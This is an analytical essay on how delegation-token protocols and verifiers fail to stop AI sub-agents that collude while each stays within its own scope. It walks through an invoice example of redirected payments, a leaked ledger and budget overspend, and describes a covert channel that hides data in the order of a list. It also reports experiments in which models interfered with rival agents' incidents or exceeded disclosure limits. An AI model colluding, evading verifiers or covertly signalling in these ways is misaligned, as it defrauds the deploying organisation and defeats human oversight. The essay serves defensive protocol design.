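# Collusion among AI sub-agents in a delegation chain: what authorization protocols enforce and what audit trails reveal

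## Delegation chains, granted scope and collusion

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop. It plans a step towards a goal, acts through a tool (such as a database query, an email service or a payment system), observes the outcome and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a model that only answers a prompt.

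An agent that receives a large task, or one that needs several kinds of expertise, often hands parts of it to other agents, and is then called the orchestrator. A sub-agent is an agent that acts on authority from another agent. It is usually a separate run of a language model, with its own instructions and memory and often its own credentials.

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a study on training a model to choose its sub-agents' permissions, describes one such task. A main agent must decide whether satellite images, survey data and legal papers support a reported change to a land boundary. It creates three sub-agents. An image analyst reads two satellite scenes and their metadata, a survey analyst checks positioning measurements against mapping standards, and a legal analyst reads the text that defines the boundary. Each returns evidence, which the main agent compares before deciding.

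The main agent also has to decide which files and tools each analyst may use. Before training, the model gave the survey analyst access to the entire survey folder and three tools. After training, it gave the same analyst read access to three files.

### Scopes, tokens and verifiers

Those two versions differ in the survey analyst's scope, which is the set of actions, spending limits and time limits that a grant states. A delegation chain is the sequence of grants that runs from a person or system, through one or more agents, to the agent that acts. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, trace authority from a human user through the organisation that deploys the agent, the orchestrator and the sub-agents, down to the tools. They add that real delegation branches and merges, so a chain is one path through a larger network. The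 boundary task has three chains, which share their first links and split at the main agent.

Attenuation means that each grant in a chain may narrow the grant before it but never widen it. An orchestrator that may spend up to $100 until noon may let a sub-agent spend up to $40 until 11 a.m., but it may not raise the limit to $150 or extend the deadline to 1 p.m. An equal grant also satisfies the rule, although an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that a sub-agent should always get less authority than its parent.

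A rule like this constrains agents only if a program checks it. A capability token is a signed credential that states what its holder may do. A verifier is the program, usually at the tool or service, that checks a token and a request, then allows or refuses the request. Such systems rely mainly on digital signatures and hashes. A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key check that the holder of the matching secret key signed a message and that the message hasn't changed since. A hash is a short value computed from a file or message. The same input always gives the same hash, and finding a different input with that hash is not feasible in practice.

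In a typical request, the sub-agent's model produces a tool call, and the software around the model sends it to the tool with the token. The verifier checks the signatures, checks that no grant in the chain exceeds the one before it, and compares the requested action with the scope at the end of the chain. If every check passes, the tool runs. Surapani and colleagues insist that the model should only propose an action and that a control outside the model should decide whether to allow it. They assume that language models are unreliable at judging what they have authority to do, but not that they are malicious.

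These protections don't ensure that a scope is well chosen. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) observes that the choice of scope may depend on a model, while cryptographic attenuation keeps later delegation from expanding the chosen scope. If the survey analyst is granted the entire folder instead of the three files, a verifier will enforce that broader scope just as exactly.

### In-scope collusion and the failures that resemble it

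In-scope collusion occurs when two or more agents, together called a coalition, cooperate to misuse authority while each acts only within its own scope. They misuse authority by producing a combined result that the person at the top of the chain did not approve, even though that person, or an agent acting for them, approved each permission involved.

Reid and colleagues use "collusion" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without claiming that the systems have human-like understanding or intent. They apply the term chiefly to agents of different organisations that converge on conduct their shared rules prohibit, whereas here the members of a coalition in a delegation chain may all work for the same orchestrator and company.

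Three other failures look similar from a distance, and the defences against them differ enough that the distinctions matter.

The simplest is an agent that exceeds its scope. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a sub-agent whose job is to analyse a quarterly document and which tries to write to the user's mailbox. Write $K_i$ for the set of capabilities that the $i$-th grant in a chain allows. The authority available at the end of the chain is the intersection of all these sets:

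$$K^* = K_1 \cap K_2 \cap \dots \cap K_n$$

The document analyst's grant does not include writing to the mailbox, so neither does $K^*$, and the system refuses the request even if an attacker completely controls the sub-agent. An auditor can later identify the exact request that exceeded the agent's scope. In-scope collusion produces no such request, because each member of the coalition acts within its own $K^*$.

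A confused deputy is an agent that someone else tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) reports that this usually happens to AI agents when an attacker plants text where the agent will read it, and the agent then uses its authority to further the attacker's goal. Surapani and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text that asks for a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance sub-agent but leaves out the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it can identify the caller but cannot detect that the request originated in a stranger's email.

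In that story, a verifier would have refused the payment if the orchestrator had kept the read-only restriction in the grant. Such failures are harder to prevent when the deputy needs the authority for its ordinary work. The O'Reilly article describes a payer that asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment. The bookkeeping agent then asks a banking agent to carry it out. Only the banking agent needs the power to move money, which sensibly limits privileges. But the banking agent relies on the bookkeeping agent's request being sound, so anyone who can trick the bookkeeping agent can get money moved.

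There is therefore no clear line between a confused deputy and a coalition. The banking agent is a confused deputy if it accepts in good faith a fraudulent request that the bookkeeper passes on, but the two agents are colluding if both follow the same fraudulent plan. The bank may receive identical requests in both cases.

Harm can also arise without collusion, when honest agents each do their own jobs and their actions combine badly. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. Each action is reasonable on its own, no single step is decisive, and an investigator can attribute the outcome only to the participating agents as a set. The O'Reilly article gives an example in which an agent that is allowed to read first-quarter revenue figures asks a charting agent for a graph, and the charting agent calls an outside service to draw it. This sends the figures outside the company. Each agent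 stays within its scope as it understands it, but the result goes beyond what anyone at the company would have approved.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that a single agent can also combine permitted actions into a prohibited outcome if the system evaluates each request without regard to earlier ones. Similarly, Surapani and colleagues note that a personal assistant that reads a calendar, a location history, emails and contacts may infer relationships that none of the four sources disclosed. In-scope collusion therefore belongs to a larger group of harms in which permissible parts form an impermissible whole. It differs from the others in that the agents' acts serve a common misuse.

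That cooperation can start in at least two ways. An attacker may give several agents the same instructions, for instance by hiding them in a document they all read. Reid and colleagues also describe "prompt infection", in which malicious instructions copy themselves from agent to agent through ordinary messages, so an attacker who reaches one agent may end up directing others. The models may also start cooperating on their own while pursuing a goal.

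A verifier cannot tell whether two agents are following an attacker's hidden text or came up with the same plan unprompted. It receives a token and a request, neither of which contains the model's reason for making the request. The agents can send exactly the same requests, with equally valid tokens, in both cases.

One response is to define collusion without reference to its cause. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) does this with a formal test of a system's configuration. Roughly, the test looks for distinct agents that can influence one another and whose separate permissions combine into something of concern. It covers agents that cooperate, agents that an attacker has compromised and agents that somebody has orchestrated badly. This seems the right approach for system designers, who have to limit the joint act whatever causes it. But because the test considers what agents could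 do together, it will also flag systems in which every agent is honest, so a positive result is not evidence that any agent has colluded. The cause matters again once something has gone wrong, because removing a poisoned document won't stop a model that finds the same plan without it.

### The invoice example

For example, a company might let an orchestrator handle supplier invoices for one hour and spend up to $5,000. The orchestrator creates six sub-agents, and each gets a grant for its part of the job.

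| Sub-agent | What its scope allows | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Read the ledger | Find the invoices that are due |
| Editor | Change suppliers' bank details | Update the record when a supplier changes banks |
| Payer 1, Payer 2, Payer 3 | Each may pay suppliers on file, up to $2,000 | Pay invoices in parallel |
| Mailer | Send email outside the company | Tell suppliers that payment is on its way |

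The orchestrator's grant covers all of these actions, and every sub-agent's grant expires at the end of the hour, so each grant satisfies attenuation. For example, a Payer's limit of $2,000 is below the orchestrator's $5,000. None of the grants looks unusual either, since each covers a task that someone in an accounts department has to do.

Three joint acts are possible in this system that the company never approved:

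- The Editor and a Payer redirect a payment. The Editor replaces a supplier's bank details with those of an account that belongs to someone else, and the Payer then pays that supplier.
- The Reader and the Mailer leak the ledger. The Reader passes its contents to the Mailer, which sends them to an outside address.
- The three Payers overspend. Each pays out $2,000, which comes to $6,000 on a task with a limit of $5,000.

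At least one designer of a delegation protocol has acknowledged acts of this kind in print. Sunil Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) is a proposal for signed tokens that carry an agent's identity, its narrowed permissions and a record of each handover. (Singla (2026), in *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, proposes an unrelated protocol with the same name.) Prakash has submitted a specification to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, as an individual draft that has no official standing so far. Prakash (2026) set out the first version in March 2026, in *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*. It lists six kinds of attack that the protocol should resist, such as forged tokens and attempts to widen a scope. Prakash added a seventh in the August revision, but neither list includes collusion.

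*AIP* (Prakash, 2026), the research paper that accompanies the specification, states more explicitly in its threat model that the protocol does not prevent sub-agents from colluding to misuse the authority they hold. The chain records who delegated to whom, so an auditor who studies it may detect some of this collusion, but Prakash leaves it out of the threats that AIP is meant to counter.

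## Finding out what a delegation token enforces

Prakash states this limit of AIP explicitly. With other protocols, readers may have to infer it from the tokens' contents, the verifier's checks and the attacks the designers tested. AIP is good practice for this because its paper describes these in enough detail to show why the tokens cannot stop the three joint acts in the invoice example.

### The blocks of a token

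An AIP token is a sequence of signed blocks. An agent can add a block at the end, but any change to an earlier block makes the signatures invalid.

The person or system that starts the task signs the token's first block, called the authority block. This block identifies the signer and sets limits for the whole chain: the tools agents may use, a budget, the maximum number of delegations and an expiry time. Each agent that passes work on appends a delegation block and signs it with its own key. A delegation block identifies the delegating and receiving agents, states the narrower scope, and gives the purpose in a field called "context". After finishing the work, the last agent may append a completion block that reports the result and the cost.

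In Prakash's example, a user's system signs an authority block that allows a search tool and an email tool, with a $5 budget and 30 minutes to run. The orchestrator appends a block that passes only the search tool to a research agent, with a $1 budget and the purpose "research query: climate policy trends". The research agent then sends the whole token to the search service with its request.

Tokens that grow in this way use an existing open format called Biscuit, which expresses its rules in Datalog, a small logic language for facts and conditions. AIP also has a compact format for a single step with no further delegation. This format is an ordinary JSON Web Token (JWT), a widely used signed token that nobody can extend after signing.

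The invoice example needs the longer format. Suppose that the company's accounts system signs the authority block at 9 a.m. and sets it to expire at 10. The orchestrator makes six copies and appends a different delegation block to each. AIP states budgets in whole cents, so the blocks look like this:

| Block | Signer | Recipient | Tools | Budget (cents) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority, the same in all six tokens | Accounts system | Orchestrator | Read ledger, edit suppliers, pay, send email | 500,000 | None required |
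| Delegation | Orchestrator | Reader | Read ledger | 0 | Find invoices due today |
| Delegation | Orchestrator | Editor | Edit suppliers | 0 | Record changes of bank |
| Delegation, one for each Payer | Orchestrator | Payer 1, 2 or 3 | Pay | 200,000 | Pay invoices due today |
| Delegation | Orchestrator | Mailer | Send email | 0 | Tell suppliers that payment is on its way |

The authority block also sets a maximum depth of 1 (AIP's default is 3). This allows one delegation block in each token, so the sub-agents cannot create sub-agents of their own.

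The table leaves out the restriction that the Payers may pay only suppliers on file. Prakash recommends a simple set of rules as the default, with templates only for tools, budget, depth and time. To enforce the supplier restriction, the company would have to write a custom rule or rely on the payment service to look up the supplier's record. But the Editor can change that record, so what a Payer's scope allows in practice depends partly on another sub-agent.

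### What the verifier checks

When Payer 1 asks the payment service to pay an invoice, it sends its token with the request. The verifier then does the following:

- It looks up the accounts system's public key and checks the signature on every block.
- It checks that the delegation block grants no more than the authority block and that both allow the requested tool. Paying is one of the orchestrator's four tools, and 200,000 cents is less than 500,000.
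- It compares the number of delegation blocks with the maximum depth.
- It checks that the token has not expired.
- It checks that the purpose field of every delegation block contains some text.

Now suppose the Editor and Payer 1 redirect a payment. At 9:10 the Editor replaces a supplier's bank details, and at 9:20 Payer 1 pays that supplier $1,900. Both requests pass every check, so the theft triggers none of the nine error codes AIP defines for refusals, which range from a missing token to a chain that is too deep.

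The purpose field doesn't help either, because the verifier only requires that it isn't empty. "Pay invoices due today" would pass whether or not it was the real purpose. Here it might be true, since the invoice could be genuine and due that day.

### The security test and the threat table

Prakash tested AIP against six kinds of attack, with 100 attempts at each. For comparison, Prakash ran the same attacks against plain JWTs and a system that accepted unsigned requests.

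| Attack | What the attacker does | AIP | Plain JWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope widening | Calls an email tool with a grant for search only | Rejected | Rejected |
| Depth violation | Delegates a second time when the limit is one | Rejected | Accepted |
| Expired token | Presents a token 60 seconds after it expired | Rejected | Rejected |
| Wrong key | Presents a token that an unrelated key signed | Rejected | Rejected |
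| Empty purpose | Delegates without giving a reason | Rejected | Accepted |
| Forgery | Changes a character of the token | Rejected | Rejected |

AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Plain JWTs stopped 400 of them, or 67%, and the unsigned system stopped none.

Plain JWTs scored 67% because they did as well as AIP on four of the six kinds of attack but failed on the other two, since they have no depth limit and do not require a purpose. The 600 attempts are also less evidence than it may seem. The verifier follows fixed rules, so the hundredth attempt to use an expired token adds little to the first. I would call these conformance tests, which are still useful because they give good evidence that the software implements six rules of the specification.

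All six attacks also involve a single dishonest party that breaks a rule, and none involves two cooperating agents. A seventh category based on the Editor and a Payer would be easy to add, and the verifier would accept every request in it under AIP's rules.

Prakash's threat table is more informative on this point. Its three columns list what AIP prevents, detects and does not address for each kind of adversary.

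For an agent that tries to widen its scope, the "prevented" column lists the rule check across all blocks, the "detected" column is empty, and the last column lists "Misuse within scope". The token therefore doesn't stop an agent from using its permitted tools for a harmful purpose, even when the agent acts alone.

For colluding agents, the "prevented" column is empty, the "detected" column has "Audit trail" and the last column has "In-scope collusion". An audit trail doesn't give a definite answer by itself, unlike the signature mismatch that the same column lists for a forged identity document, which a program can test for. After the redirected payment, the delegation blocks would show that the orchestrator created an Editor and a Payer for two ordinary purposes, as it does every day. Somebody would still have to notice that the bank details changed ten minutes before the payment, which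 the delegation blocks don't record.

### Three valid grants that exceed the budget

Three valid grants totaling $6,000 under a parent grant of $5,000 are enough to cause the overspend, without false bank details or a misleading purpose.

AIP permits this because its budgets are ceilings for each token and not running balances. Write $B$ for the parent's budget and $b_1, \dots, b_n$ for the budgets of its $n$ sub-agents. Attenuation requires

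$$b_i \le B \quad \text{for each } i,$$

whereas the company wants

$$b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_n \le B.$$

The first condition does not imply the second, since it would allow the orchestrator to give each Payer the full $5,000, for a total of $15,000. The depth limit doesn't prevent this because it restricts only the length of a chain. None of AIP's delegation rules limits how many sub-agents an orchestrator can create.

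Even the $6,000 limit holds only if something keeps each Payer to its own $2,000. According to Prakash, the verifier checks that the stated budget is not negative but does not track cumulative spending, which is the job of the runtime (the software that runs the agents). Without that tracking, Payer 1 could use its token for two payments of $1,500 and exceed its ceiling without a partner.

The orchestrator could instead divide the money in advance and give each Payer about $1,666, which would keep the total below $5,000 if the runtime enforced each share. But then no Payer could pay an $1,800 invoice, even with most of the budget unspent. The verifier also would not stop the orchestrator from handing out more.

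*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) interprets AIP's budgets the same way and describes the general problem. Two sub-agents can hold the same narrow scope when only one unit of budget remains, and narrowing their tokens offline cannot determine which of them owns that unit.

The verifier lacks the information to add up the grants, because sibling sub-agents carry separate branches of the delegation chain. Payer 1's token contains the authority block and Payer 1's own delegation block, with no mention of Payer 2 or Payer 3. A payment service could keep a running total for each authority block, which all the siblings share, but it would have to store that total outside the tokens.

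AIP's verifier can't take account of siblings because it is designed to decide without asking a central authorization server. The same design makes AIP fast, and in a test with a live language model, its operations took about 2.4 milliseconds out of 2.7 seconds. To take account of siblings, the verifier would have to consult a shared record.

Tokens do limit a coalition in one respect. *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (2026) proves, for a different token design, that the members of a coalition cannot go beyond the purposes they have received between them. The only exceptions are operations that honest holders carry out. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures or find two inputs with the same hash. If $K^*_i$ is the authority at the end of member $i$'s chain, the coalition $C$ can reach at most

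$$K_C = \bigcup_{i \in C} K^*_i$$

by its own actions. A Payer and the Mailer cannot combine their tokens into permission to read the ledger, because neither has it. AIP's signatures should have the same effect, although Prakash does not prove a theorem about coalitions.

But the bound does not imply that $K_C$ is safe, because the Editor and a Payer already hold everything they need to redirect a payment. Detecting this requires examining the agents as a set. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* does this by defining its collusion test only for sets of two or more agents. A verifier that receives one token at a time cannot run such a test.

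### SentinelAgent's claim to cover collusion

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a more centralised design for US federal agencies. A trusted program called the Delegation Authority Service signs every token, intercepts every tool call and checks the output. It does not use a language model to follow instructions, so text planted in a document cannot take it over. Unlike AIP's verifier, it can see all the branches.

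Patil lists seven kinds of adversary, including "collusive agents", two or more agents that coordinate through a side channel. A side channel here is any way for agents to exchange information that the audit trail does not record. In a table, Patil identifies four of the design's seven properties, P4 to P7, as defenses against these agents, and in the text claims complete coverage of all seven kinds of adversary.

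Later in the same paper, Patil defers collusive agents to future work and lists collusion through side channels among the problems that remain unaddressed. The definitions of the four properties help to explain the discrepancy:

| Property | Guarantee | Effect on the redirected payment |
|---|---|---|
| P4, forensic reconstructibility | An investigator can recover the chain of grants behind any action | Yields two valid chains, with nothing to connect them |
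| P5, bounded containment | Once the service detects a violation, it limits how many unauthorized actions can follow | Never starts, because neither agent commits a violation |
| P6, scope-action conformance | An agent can make only the calls on a signed list | Allows both calls, since both are on the lists |
| P7, output conformance | An agent can return only permitted types of output | Allows two ordinary confirmations |

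P6 and P7 catch colluding agents that break their own rules. If the Reader itself tried to email the ledger, P6 would block the call. P4 and P5 are useful after somebody discovers the collusion by other means. The ticks in the table are defensible if they mean that these properties restrict what colluding agents can do, but they don't show that the design catches in-scope collusion.

Under P7, the company could permit the Reader to return only a list of invoices due, and the service would then block an output labelled "full ledger". But Patil acknowledges that P7 checks the label and not the content, so the Reader could put other ledger entries into an output labelled as a list of invoices. And if the Reader and the Mailer have an unrecorded channel, the Reader could send the ledger to the Mailer without passing it through the service.

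SentinelAgent's handling of delegation chains that share data is the part that comes closest to the Editor and the Payer, though it is not among the properties that Patil ticks. When one chain changes a record that another chain reads, the service rechecks the second chain's scope and purpose. Patil tried 50 combinations of chains and found 5 with conflicting writes, all of which the notifications handled.

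In the invoice example, the service would receive a notification that the Editor had changed a record Payer 1 relies on. The recheck would probably pass, since Payer 1 still has permission to pay and still claims to be paying invoices. But the notification connects two branches that AIP keeps separate, and the company could use it to hold the payment for review. Patil does not test this mechanism against colluding agents.

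The benchmark does not test them directly either. Of its 516 scenarios, 366 are harmless and 150 are attacks. The full system caught every attack and blocked none of the harmless scenarios. P6 alone caught 130 attacks, and P7 caught the 20 in which an agent used a permitted call but produced a forbidden type of output.

Patil reports generating the attacks by combining each kind of adversary, which would include colluding agents, with each attack category. The categories are things like unauthorized calls, expired tokens and forbidden outputs. If two colluding agents make an unauthorized call, the benchmark tests whether the service blocks the call, which could be tested just as well with a single agent. No category covers permitted calls by several agents that add up to something forbidden.

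Patil acknowledges that the same person designed the defence and the benchmark, and built the attack categories so that P2 (a check on the stated intent), P6 or P7 could catch them. Patil also writes that an attack would succeed if it used a permitted call, a permitted type of output and a harmless description, as in-scope collusion does.

For formal verification, Patil used a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach, and found no violations of six properties in about 2.7 million states. This is good evidence that the design keeps those properties, but none of them concerns the combined effect of two agents' permitted actions.

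### A broker, an identity system and rules for delegation

*Delegation Without Trust* also puts a central program, called a broker, between agents and tools. The broker blocks four threats, none of which is collusion: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent induced by planted text to exceed its permissions, and a compromised sub-agent with too broad a scope. It also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens.

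In its most striking result, a single compromised sub-agent in a simulated environment could take all 8,100 possible actions when agents shared one broad credential. With the broker, it could take 1.5 on average over 2,000 random scenarios. Two authors from VotalAI, which sells a related product, ran the test on unreleased code and built the unprotected system themselves. Still, one would expect narrower grants to reduce the number of actions available to a compromised agent.

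If each of six compromised sub-agents could take 1.5 actions, the coalition could take at most about nine on average. The number of actions is a poor measure of what a coalition can do, because the redirected payment takes only two.

The threat model allows an attacker to control any agent's model and does not limit the attacker to one agent. The security goal, however, is only that each hijacked agent cannot exceed the authority delegated to it. A coalition of hijacked agents can therefore succeed even if every member stays within its own authority.

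The broker also ties each token to the identity of the agent that holds it, so another agent cannot use a stolen copy. AIP offers less protection here, since Prakash leaves it to other measures to prevent replay before a token expires. This difference matters less for collusion, because Payer 1 does not need the Editor's token if the Editor makes the change itself.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on identity. It gives each agent a signed card that binds it to its developer, code, operator and the setting in which it runs. A sub-agent's card can carry only a subset of its parent's permissions. The developer and the operator set limits at separate stages, so someone who takes over the operator's account cannot exceed what the developer declared. Zou and colleagues argue that AIP lacks this protection, because a compromised root issuer could create a token with full permissions.

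InterSAGE also has a rule for two agents that work together. If agents $A$ and $B$ have permissions $S_A$ and $S_B$, a session between them can use at most

$$S_A \cap S_B,$$

which the receiving agent's own policy may narrow further. For the Editor and a Payer, the intersection is empty. This prevents either from borrowing the other's permissions through the session. But they can still divide the work and each use its own permissions outside it, which gives the coalition the union of the two sets.

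For this purpose, InterSAGE mostly adds evidence. Agents sign a linked record of their tool calls, delegations, messages and payments, and the cards would let an investigator check whether two suspicious agents share a developer or an operator. Zou and colleagues do not include collusion in their list of six threats, and they place the misuse of authorized capabilities after a prompt injection outside the protocol's scope. They describe their work as a positioning paper and leave formal verification, performance measurements and adversarial tests to later publications.

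*AgentCap* (2026) adds rules about which types of agent may delegate to which. For example, the company could forbid an Editor to delegate to a Payer. The verifier also checks every link from the last agent back to the root, without relying on earlier results. Neither measure affects the invoice coalition, because the orchestrator gave the Editor and the Payer their grants directly and neither delegates to the other.

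Prakash, Patil, and Zou et al. each publish a table comparing their design with rival designs, and each design gets full or nearly full marks in its own table. None of the three tables has a row for collusion.

### Questions to put to a specification

- Does the security guarantee apply to each agent separately or to any set of agents?
- What information does the verifier have when it decides? In particular, can it see what sibling sub-agents hold and what they have already done?
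- Is a budget a ceiling for one token or a balance that several agents share, and which program keeps the count?
- Does any scope depend on data that another sub-agent can change?
- If the designers claim to detect collusion, what program or person does the detecting, and from which records?
- Do the tests include at least two agents that cooperate while every request stays within its sender's scope?
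- Who built the tests, and could an attack in them succeed without breaking a rule that the verifier already checks?

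## Why approving every request does not control the group

Reid and colleagues recommend an authorization check at every privileged action, not only at the start of a task, because handoffs, delays and changes of context can make an earlier approval out of date. Surapani and colleagues also say a system should decide what to allow at each tool call. These checks would stop a Payer from using its grant after the hour was up, but repeating the same kind of check more often makes no difference to a coalition whose requests all pass. Surapani and colleagues name limits on aggregation, meaning the combined effect of many permitted actions, as one of the two main gaps in agent authorization.

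A short proof shows why more frequent checks cannot close this gap.

### Two runs that send the same requests

Let $V(t, r)$ be the verifier's decision to allow or refuse a request $r$ that arrives with a token $t$. The request includes its time of arrival, and we assume that the decision depends only on $t$ and $r$.

A run is everything that happens while the agents carry out a task once. Suppose that an honest run $H$ and a colluding run $C$ both send the verifier the same sequence of tokens and requests:

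$$(t_1, r_1), (t_2, r_2), \dots, (t_n, r_n)$$

Each $V(t_i, r_i)$ has only one value, so the verifier makes the same decisions in both runs. If it allows all of $H$, it also allows all of $C$, and the joint act succeeds. If it refuses any request in $C$, it refuses the same request in $H$, and some honest work doesn't get done. Deciding at random doesn't help, because a verifier that refuses a tenth of such requests does so in both honest and colluding runs.

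Here are two such runs for the redirected payment:

| Time | Token | Request | In the honest run | In the colluding run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:10 | Editor's | Set the supplier's account to X | The supplier has changed banks, and X is its new account | X belongs to someone else |
| 9:20 | Payer 1's | Pay the supplier $1,900 | The invoice is due | The invoice is due, and Payer 1 knows where the money will go |

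Both requests are routine, since suppliers do change banks and the task is to pay invoices. The runs differ in who owns account X and in what the agents are trying to do, and neither fact appears in a token or a request. The same argument applies to each verifier if one protects the supplier file and another protects the payment service.

A verifier that checks one request at a time is even easier to get past, because each request in a colluding run only has to be normal in some honest run, not the same one for every request. No honest run of the invoice task pays out $6,000 in total, but many could include a $2,000 payment by one of the Payers.

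This is a worst-case argument. Real colluders might be careless and pay an invoice that isn't due or change a record at an odd hour. The proof only shows that a coalition can avoid refusal if it knows what honest requests look like and can achieve its aim using only such requests.

### What the argument assumes

The argument has three premises: the verifier keeps no memory of other requests and has no other source of information; the members' scopes are wide enough for the joint act; and the agents can pass information to each other. The three joint acts in the invoice example depend on these premises to different degrees. The table shows what happens to each act if only one premise is false.

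| Joint act | The verifier remembers other requests | The scopes are too narrow | The agents cannot exchange information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected payment | Still possible, because an honest run can contain the same two requests | Impossible if no sub-agent may change bank details | Still possible, because the Editor's change diverts any payment that Payer 1 makes on schedule |
| Leaked ledger | Harder, because the verifier can look for ledger entries in outgoing email | Impossible if no sub-agent may send email outside the company | Impossible, because the Mailer has nothing to send |
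| Overspend | Impossible if the verifier keeps a total and stops at $5,000 | Impossible if the Payers' limits add up to $5,000 or less | Still possible, because each Payer can spend up to its own limit |

If the Editor diverts the payment without telling Payer 1, Payer 1 is a confused deputy rather than a partner, but the money goes to the same account as it would if the two were colluding.

### A verifier that remembers

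*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls the general pattern a compositional authorization failure. This is a run, or a pair of runs, in which every action passes its own check but the whole violates a global policy. The global policy is what the user authorized for the whole task. The overspend fits this definition if the three Payers' requests count as parts of a single run.

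They also measured how often a live agent fails in this way. Qwen3-30B worked on a calendar task 60 times per condition, and the user had consented to a limited amount of disclosure. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 runs, each time through actions that were individually permitted. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose left 20 failures, which is no measurable improvement. A guard that tracked total disclosure and refused anything beyond the limit left no failures and blocked none of 120 harmless runs.

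That experiment had one agent. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar failure with several agents in *Deny Without Disabling*. In their basic set-up, three worker agents each contribute part of a protected record, and another agent combines the parts and proposes to send the record to a forbidden destination. A reviewer that checked each contribution separately allowed 413 of 480 forbidden sends, while one that checked them together allowed none. Both allowed 459 of the 480 uses that the task required, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more legitimate work.

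This is strong evidence that the verifier's narrow view causes the failure, since the proposals, the policy and the contributions were the same in both conditions. It is weaker evidence of how often the problem occurs. Zhang and colleagues themselves divided the record among the workers, and no worker was trying to evade the check. When they had models write the contributions, the forbidden record was assembled in only 3 of 60 cases, all with the same model combining the contributions.

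Even a reviewer with memory sometimes failed in the experiments. The reviewer has to match the combined pieces to a record that someone has registered as protected. When the experimenters spread a record across as many agents as possible, the reviewer missed the match in 19 of 168 cases, although it had every piece, and the forbidden action could then proceed.

Unlike a total or a protected record, the redirected payment gives the verifier nothing definite to look for. Even with the full history of the run, the verifier would find only a change of bank details followed by a payment, and suppliers sometimes change banks just before an invoice falls due. It could hold every payment that follows a recent change, but it would hold honest payments too. To tell the two runs apart, it needs to know who owns account X, and even a complete history of the agents' requests doesn't show that.

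### Scopes wide enough for the joint act

If a joint act needs an action that no member's scope allows, some member has to request that action, and the verifier refuses. The argument then fails, because no honest run contains that request. The number of members an act needs depends on how the orchestrator has divided the actions among them.

The attenuation guarantee in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* covers each agent separately, and it would hold for both the Editor and Payer 1 throughout the theft.

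*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) includes a proposition called "Collusion Resistance", which might seem to go further. The design gives each agent a tier that depends on its robustness, and higher tiers qualify for more demanding tasks. Write $f(R(A_j))$ for the tier of agent $A_j$, where $R(A_j)$ lists its robustness on several dimensions. The tier of a delegation chain is that of its weakest member:

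$$f_{\text{chain}} = \min_j f(R(A_j))$$

Agents with different weaknesses therefore cannot combine their strengths to qualify for a higher tier, but the redirected payment doesn't require one. If the Editor and Payer 1 both qualify for their ordinary tasks, the proposition doesn't limit what they can do by combining those tasks. Its proof also treats every path through the coalition as one delegation chain, but the Editor and Payer 1 are on separate chains and neither delegates to the other.

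Narrowing the agents' scopes helps only to the extent that they can work without the permissions it removes. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) shows this in an experiment with two agents that compete rather than collude. Each must resolve one security incident before a deadline, and both need the same escalation slot, which goes to the more severe incident. An agent can hinder its rival by altering the rival's incident, which is outside its assignment, or by exaggerating the severity of its own.

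Kanchi tried two defenses that enforce the assignment, one with fixed rules and one with a model that judges each action before it runs. Both blocked every attempt to alter the rival's incident. In the version where both agents had time to finish, the defenses reduced the rival's avoidable missed deadlines from 15 and 14 in 40 runs to at most 1. Neither detected an exaggerated severity, because each agent is allowed to set the severity of its own incident. The company could remove that permission, but then the agents could not correct a severity that was too low.

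Models differ widely in whether they take such opportunities. In the condition that most encouraged interference, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted on its rival's resources in 52 of 52 runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in none of 100. In the calendar experiment, a second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the disclosure limit, even without a guard. A system might therefore be safe because of the model it runs, and changing the model could make it unsafe even if the tokens and the verifier stay the same.

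### The confinement problem

The remaining premise is that the agents can pass information to each other. The collusion test in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* includes this premise by requiring a path of influence between the agents. This fits the case of the leaked ledger, where the Reader must get the contents to the Mailer. It fits the overspend less well, because the Payers may have received the same instructions from one poisoned document and need no further communication.

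Cutting off communication is an old problem in computer security. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else wrote. Access controls can stop the program from reading the customer's other data. But the program needs its input to work, and it might send that input to its owner, with whom it in effect forms a coalition of two. Lampson calls preventing this leak the confinement problem.

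Some of the possible leaks are obvious. The program could write the data to a file that its owner can read, send a message, or remember the data until the owner next calls it. Others are harder to notice:

- The program could encode the data in the bill for its services, since the owner has to receive a copy.
- It could open and close a file in a pattern, while another program repeatedly tests whether the file is locked.
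- It could vary how heavily it uses the machine, while another program measures the effect on performance.

Lampson distinguishes storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication at all.

The invoice example has a legitimate channel of this kind. Suppose the Reader may return only a list of the invoices due, which the orchestrator passes to the Mailer so that it can write to the suppliers. Ten invoices can appear in $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ different orders, so the order alone can encode any amount up to about $36,000, to the cent. If the Reader and the Mailer share a code, the Reader can use the order to send the Mailer a figure from elsewhere in the ledger, even though the list contains only invoices the Mailer is supposed to receive.

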